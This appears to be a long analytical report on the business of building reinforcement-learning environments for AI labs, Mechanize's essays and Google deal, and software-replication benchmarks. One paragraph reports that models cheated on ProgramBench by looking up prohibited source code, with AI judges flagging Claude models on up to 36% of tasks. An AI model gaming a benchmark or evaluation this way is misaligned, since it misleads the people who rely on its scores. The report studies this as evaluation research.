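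The market has room for many suppliers. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment companies at the start of 2026. In October the startup Plato raised $16 million from investors including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, to build simulated workplaces for AI agents, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Meanwhile, some kinds of tasks have become free. In July 2026, Prime Intellect, which had earlier paid outside developers bounties to build environments, published 365,000 tasks. Even at $200 each, they would have cost $73 million. A large free supply should push down the price of ordinary tasks and leave paid suppliers with work that is difficult, private or made to order. That shift is consistent with Mechanize's forecast for the expensive end of the market, but the free supply also gives labs a reason to keep using cheap tasks alongside expensive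 ones.

### Specialists and contractors

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued for expensive labour in *Sweatshop data is over*, a month before the pricing essay. They write that early AI models learned from simple labels that workers produced for a few dollars an hour. They argue that newer models have mastered the basics but struggle with long projects, so skilled specialists must teach them full time. In their view, even skilled contractors are unsuitable if they work sporadically and never build up context.

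Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running. An environment that teaches this job has to test whether a system survives failures, resists attacks and copes with growing traffic, as well as whether it works under controlled conditions. They say coding tools fell short of these standards because their training mostly rewarded code that passed simple tests.

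They also compare GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to data. The comparison shows that training material limits what a model can do, but it gives little evidence about who should produce that material, since the people whose writing trained GPT-3 were not specialists hired to teach it.

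Billy Perrigo, a journalist who had reported on low-paid data workers in Kenya, replied in Time with *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025). Perrigo agrees that the large sums now go to expert data but disputes that sweatshop data is over. Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that the number of traditional data workers was growing. Many of the people who once labelled data or moderated content now check whether AI models work as intended.

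Later evidence is also mixed. Amazon planned to close Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online jobs, on 30 September 2026. The marketplace once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). But customers also used it for surveys and other work unrelated to AI, so its closure is weak evidence about low-paid AI training work.

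An article from Rutgers University describes simple annotation as largely over at frontier labs, as Mechanize predicted, but says that the experts who have replaced the annotators are hourly contractors in a new gig economy. Expertise has become more important, but it has not brought the full-time jobs that Besiroglu and colleagues expected.

Suppliers of contract labour have also moved into building environments. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI labs, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the hard part. This contradicts the claim in "Sweatshop data is over" that experts' knowledge and skill are the bottleneck, though it supports Mechanize's preference for a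 small permanent team, which is easier to manage.

### Mass production or hand-built tasks?

The replication training essay and the pricing essay seem to recommend different products. In June 2025 Barnett and colleagues proposed turning the internet's existing software into a vast supply of tasks. In August Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would turn from procedurally generated tasks to the work of experts who "spend months developing sustained context and crafting individualized tasks".

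The two are easier to reconcile if a task is to rebuild a whole program. Someone has already paid for the original software, which is the most expensive part, so the environment builder can spend money on good tests. Long tasks also justify higher prices. If an attempt used 10 million tokens, the August method would put the task's lifetime compute cost at $48,000, so a lab could sensibly pay thousands of dollars for it.

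Suppose each such task cost $5,000 to build. The 10,000 years of work in the June essay would take 120,000 month-long tasks and cost $600 million, which is less than Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending. But at a salary of $350,000, or about $175 an hour, $5,000 buys less than 29 hours of an engineer's time. At that rate, building all the tasks by hand would occupy about 1,700 engineers for a year, so mass production would need either a far larger workforce than Mechanize's or a great deal of automation.

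Salaries also limit how much craft can go into a cheaper task. A price of $2,400 covers less than 14 hours of the same engineer's time, before bonuses, equity or profit. An engineer would have to finish nearly three such tasks a week to cover a base salary, or about three a month if four labs each bought a copy. An engineer could still spend months learning one area and then make many tasks in it.

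Mechanize's recruitment suggests that its work falls somewhere between the approaches the two essays describe. Its *Junior Software Engineer* advert makes each recruit responsible for a task from the idea to the finished grader. The recruit runs frontier models against the task and revises it until it is rigorous and fair. The recruit also directs coding agents. A similar advert invites applications from people about to graduate and requires no experience with AI. Those engineers may be very able, but they are hardly the veterans with deep expertise whom "Sweatshop data is over" calls for.

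The essays conflict over automation. Erdil and colleagues group it with cheap, low-quality production, but later work suggests that automated production need not be either. ProgramGym's agents used 83 million tokens to build each environment. That would cost about $1,250 at Grok 4's output price, although most of the tokens agents use are input, which costs less. Ye and colleagues found that a small verified set of tasks beat a much larger unfiltered one, which supports the preference for quality over quantity, but agents built the tasks and did much of the checking. If agents keep getting better at this, labs may get high-quality tasks without the labour-intensive process that Mechanize predicted.

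In "Sweatshop data is over", Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that training on checkable problems will produce models that can prove theorems and solve puzzles but can't cope with open-ended work. They write that a simple scoring script cannot measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Replication training depends on checkable results, so by their argument labs would need other environments as well.

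### The Google deal

On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize. According to 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, four people familiar with the talks said the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion, though its details could still change. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and receive a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Both companies declined to comment.

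Under that plan, Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of its technology, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). A non-exclusive licence would also let it continue selling to Google's competitors. Google made similar deals with the coding startup Windsurf and the chatbot company Character.AI. Such deals give the buyer staff and technology while avoiding the antitrust review that a full acquisition can bring.

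SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) links Google's interest to the weakness of its coding agents, which many considered worse than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In September Business Insider reported that Google had completed the hiring deal. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) says that Tamay Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows him at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved too. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business. IT之家 gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the final price remains unconfirmed.

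If Google did pay $1.5 billion, it paid three times Mechanize's April valuation for a non-exclusive licence and some of the company's roughly 35 staff. This would be strong evidence that at least one lab valued the skill of building environments. It would be weaker evidence about the price of tasks, because Google was also hiring researchers in a competitive market.

The people who moved work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. Barber and Denain found that labs also use environments at this stage, by recording successful attempts and training models to imitate them. They heard that labs were building more environments in-house, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their training priorities secret. Erdil and colleagues had predicted that suppliers with deep expertise would gain a lasting advantage, but labs can hire their experts.

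### An interest in the answer

Mechanize had a financial interest in persuading labs that environments were scarce and that cheap ones were wasteful. "Sweatshop data is over" and "Cheap RL tasks will waste compute" both end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The two least certain choices in the pricing essay, using the full API price and setting task spending nearly equal to compute spending, both raise its estimate of what a lab should pay a company like Mechanize.

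The founders may have believed the argument before they built a business on it. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI and Erdil worked there, and people who think environments are the bottleneck have a good reason to start making them. Their ties to Epoch AI also mean that its coverage is not entirely independent support, although Barber and Denain gathered their prices from people across the industry.

Mechanize also published enough of its reasoning for others to find the errors. Anyone can replace the $15 figure or the 64 attempts and redo the calculation. In the essays, Mechanize acknowledges limits that don't help sales, such as how rarely engineers need an exact copy of existing software. Labs can test the central commercial claim themselves by training one model on cheap tasks and another on expensive ones with the same compute. Outsiders must rely on reported prices, which show what labs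 pay but not whether the tasks are worth the price.

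## Can models now rebuild software, and does the skill carry over?

Two public benchmarks from spring 2026 test models on the kind of replication task that Mechanize proposed for training. Their first results seemed to conflict. One model recreated a 16,000-line program almost perfectly on MirrorCode, but none of the nine models tested on ProgramBench fully reproduced any of 200 programs, more than half of which were smaller than the MirrorCode program.

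### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether AI agents can rebuild 25 programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools, bioinformatics software and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI built the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The agent gets documentation, sample tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read, and has no internet access. The agent's program must print exactly what the original prints. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, so a program that only looks up the visible answers will fail. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes every test.

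The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At the $175 an hour implied by Mechanize's mid-level salary, that labour would cost between $14,000 and $119,000. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one for an obscure command that edits dates, a difference few users would notice. Gotree still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

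RL on such tasks could be expensive. At $251 per attempt, a group of 64 attempts would cost about $16,000, and using a task five times, as Mechanize assumes in its pricing essay, would cost about $80,000.

Opus 4.7 scored 56% when the full benchmark launched in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have managed only about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar tool. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

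Epoch AI now runs a leaderboard with different settings, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and get three attempts of up to seven days and 10 billion tokens each. The original evaluation used all 25 programs and had no time limit, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A model could easily score lower on the leaderboard than an older model did at launch and still be better at rebuilding software. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved.

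### Why ProgramBench looked so different

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on rebuilding 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent works from the same kinds of material as on MirrorCode but sees none of the tests. At launch in May, no model passed every test for any program. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

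| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Program size | gotree has about 16,000 lines | median of 8,635 lines |
| Tests the agent can run while working | about two thirds | none |
| Time limit | none | 6 hours |
| Cost of Opus 4.7's work | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Opus 4.7's score | 56% | 0% fully solved, 3% almost solved |

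Size explains why models couldn't rebuild FFmpeg, but not why every model failed on every program. The smallest program has 212 lines, and *SpecFirst* (2026), another study that uses the benchmark, counts 28 of the 200 programs as easy.

Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench program. ProgramBench's six-hour limit was rarely the obstacle, because agents chose to submit in 98% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands. On MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests at any time and see that its program still fails some of them, while a ProgramBench agent has to think of its own checks and decide when it has done enough. A larger budget would therefore have helped little unless something also pushed the agents to keep working.

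Better agent software can provide that push, as Program-Agent did for the untrained Qwen model in the ProgramGym experiments. Higher reasoning settings may also help. Less than a week after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program at each of its two highest settings, once in C and once in Python.

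The quality of the specification matters too. MirrorCode gives the agent sample tests that show which behaviour counts. On ProgramBench, another agent wrote the tests with access to the source code, and the model being tested must discover the same behaviour from outside. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. The tests are fair in the sense that the agent could always run the same command on the original program and see the answer. But an agent that knows an option exists may still not know which of its thousands of possible inputs to try. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a new set of 50 tasks built on the same idea, likewise describes the documentation as only part of the specification.

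Finally, a perfect score is a harsh standard, and even the celebrated gotree result would have failed it. The median ProgramBench program has 770 tests. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99.5% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all only 2% of the time. The real odds are better because one bug can cause several failures.

ProgramBench scores quickly rose far above those at launch. By autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly almost solved about 70% of the programs, and Claude Fable 5.2 fully solved 19% in a separate run by the testing company Vals AI. The two runs may have used different settings.

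### Mechanize's own test

Mechanize released a public example of its approach in May 2026. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) ask agents to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch in the programming language Rust. An emulator is a program that imitates a machine, in this case a handheld games console, closely enough to run its software.

The console has no internal source of randomness, so pressing the same buttons at the same moments always produces the same gameplay. This lets the grading avoid a problem that usually makes games hard to use for replication tasks. Mechanize recorded sequences of presses, such as those needed to finish the first few levels of a game. The grader feeds them to both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, an established open-source emulator, and compares every frame. Other tests check sound and details of the hardware, but the replays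 count most towards the overall score that Epoch AI reports. The method wouldn't work for an online game or most websites, because they aren't fully predictable.

CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval* page lists ten models, all older than the autumn's releases. GPT-5.5 leads with 53%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 49% and two larger Claude models with 44%. Five models scored 7% or less. Because Sonnet beat larger Claude models, readers should be careful about drawing conclusions from this one task. Mechanize also says that the rankings do not necessarily reflect general engineering ability.

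The test is more useful as evidence about Mechanize's product. Mechanize says the test resembles its confidential work for labs, and it treats benchmarks and RL environments as nearly interchangeable. It also argues that carelessly built benchmarks can make models look weak, citing an OpenAI review of part of SWE-bench Verified that found nearly 60% of the reviewed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. This finding supports the view that good graders are hard to build, although Mechanize profits from that difficulty.

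AI was also rebuilding software outside benchmarks. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using it to recover the source code of commercial games, which had once taken volunteer teams years.

### Memory, practice or skill?

These results show that models can rebuild a good deal of software, but not how they learned to. Labs don't publish their training mix, so outsiders can't tell how many replication tasks, if any, Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.2 trained on. Better pretraining, other RL environments and longer working time could each have raised the scores.

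The models may also have read the original code during pretraining, since the public targets are open-source programs. Epoch AI screened its targets for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Vetto points out that even a model that has read a program's code many times may be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

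Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried to measure how much models relied on memory by making them use a different programming language from the original. If models were reproducing memorized code, their scores should have dropped. Two Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the rest barely changed. The test is hard to interpret because the rule also changed which languages models chose. Python's share rose from 36% of runs to 51%, and some models may write Python better than other languages.

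The finished code looks little like the originals. Among solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals, and 3 files instead of 15. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though a model could still remember a file format or an algorithm and write its own version. The solutions also illustrate Mechanize's admission that graders can't easily score maintainability. Models tended to put nearly everything in a few long files, which would be unpleasant for a team to maintain, but behavioural tests wouldn't detect the problem.

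Models also cheat when given the chance. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues allowed internet access but prohibited looking up the source code, a panel of AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21%. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for the stronger models. A lab that relied on such judges during training would reward some of the cheating by mistake. Removing the internet connection is much safer, and MirrorCode also grades the finished program on a separate machine that doesn't have the original. Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat under these conditions, and none succeeded.

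Practice on similar tasks is a separate problem. The ProgramBench paper notes that its method for constructing tasks can also produce training data, and ProgramGym uses much the same method. Epoch AI has released 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs and kept three private. A model that trains on hundreds of rebuilding tasks may learn useful routines for them, such as trying every option in the help text and comparing outputs byte by byte. Its score on a new program would then show skill at rebuilding programs, but not necessarily at anything else.

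The training experiments by Ye et al. and Chen et al. are better evidence of transfer than any leaderboard, because they compare the same model before and after training and test it on other kinds of software work. Training improved the models' results, but all the tests still involved software.

### Adapting to unfamiliar work

Barnett and colleagues also predicted that models would adapt quickly to tasks outside their training environments. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out by acting, comes closer to testing this. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every puzzle, while frontier models scored below 1%.

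Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's November reviews. Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. This rapid rise fits the essay's forecast and counts against the idea that RL produces only narrow coding skill.

But the puzzles stopped being unfamiliar once the benchmark was public. Labs could then build thousands of similar ones, which would be an excellent use of RL environments but not the generality that Barnett and colleagues described. The low scores in March also count against their forecast, because labs had by then been scaling RL for well over a year and the resulting models still could not handle a new kind of puzzle that ordinary people could.

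Ordinary professional work is harder to train for in this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

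On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Replication training would do little to help models come up with new ideas or judge which findings matter, because the original program determines what to build. But Barnett and colleagues expected it to cure the habit of settling for a first attempt, which resembles the early submissions on ProgramBench. Either labs haven't trained much on replication tasks, or persistence learned on tasks with a grader carries over poorly to tasks without one.

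Epoch AI's test shows that a model can score near the top of many benchmarks and still fall short on tasks that nobody designed as tests. The test is small and its standard is high, so the models may still be useful for research.

### A jump or the same line?

Mechanize's forecast of a "GPT-3 moment" implies that models will improve suddenly once labs train them on enough good environments. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued against a similar expectation in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Some people had told him that RL's results had been disappointing because the environments were poor, and that progress would speed up sharply once labs had better ones.

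Greenblatt agreed that better environments would matter a great deal, but argued that the existing trend already included improvements of this kind. AI progress looks steady from outside because labs keep finding new advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Progress would slow if labs stopped finding them. He therefore thought better environments would probably sustain the trend rather than accelerate it. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining.

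One reply is that labs had neglected environments until 2025, so the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the money and staff for environments would have to come from other projects nearly as valuable, which would limit the net gain. Another reply is that models might soon build their own environments and start a feedback loop. Greenblatt expected that effect to grow gradually, because models would help people make mediocre environments long before they could make excellent ones alone. He guessed that models would be able to build high-quality environments mostly on their own in about three years. The following year, ProgramGym's agents did most of the work of building environments, though people designed the process and nearly all the resulting tasks were easy.

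The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides a check on his argument. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. RL thus coincided with a sharp increase in the pace of progress. But the increase began nine months before Mechanize's forecast, when public examples of RL still relied mostly on maths and coding problems with easily checked answers.

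Scores kept rising at almost the same rate over the next year. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of 15 points. Labs were buying many more environments during that time, and the result was close to Greenblatt's prediction.

The months after that fit his view less well. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the start of September, when the trend line had reached 165. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, and in November Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's 11 November newsletter. The trend line was at 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice the usual pace.

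Two releases are too few to establish a new trend, and Epoch AI fitted its line to data from 1 September, before either release. If the acceleration lasts, it will count against Greenblatt's forecast of steady progress, but that alone would not prove Mechanize right. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, and AI systems now do part of the labs' research. Better environments may also have contributed, but the index can't separate their effect from that of the other causes.
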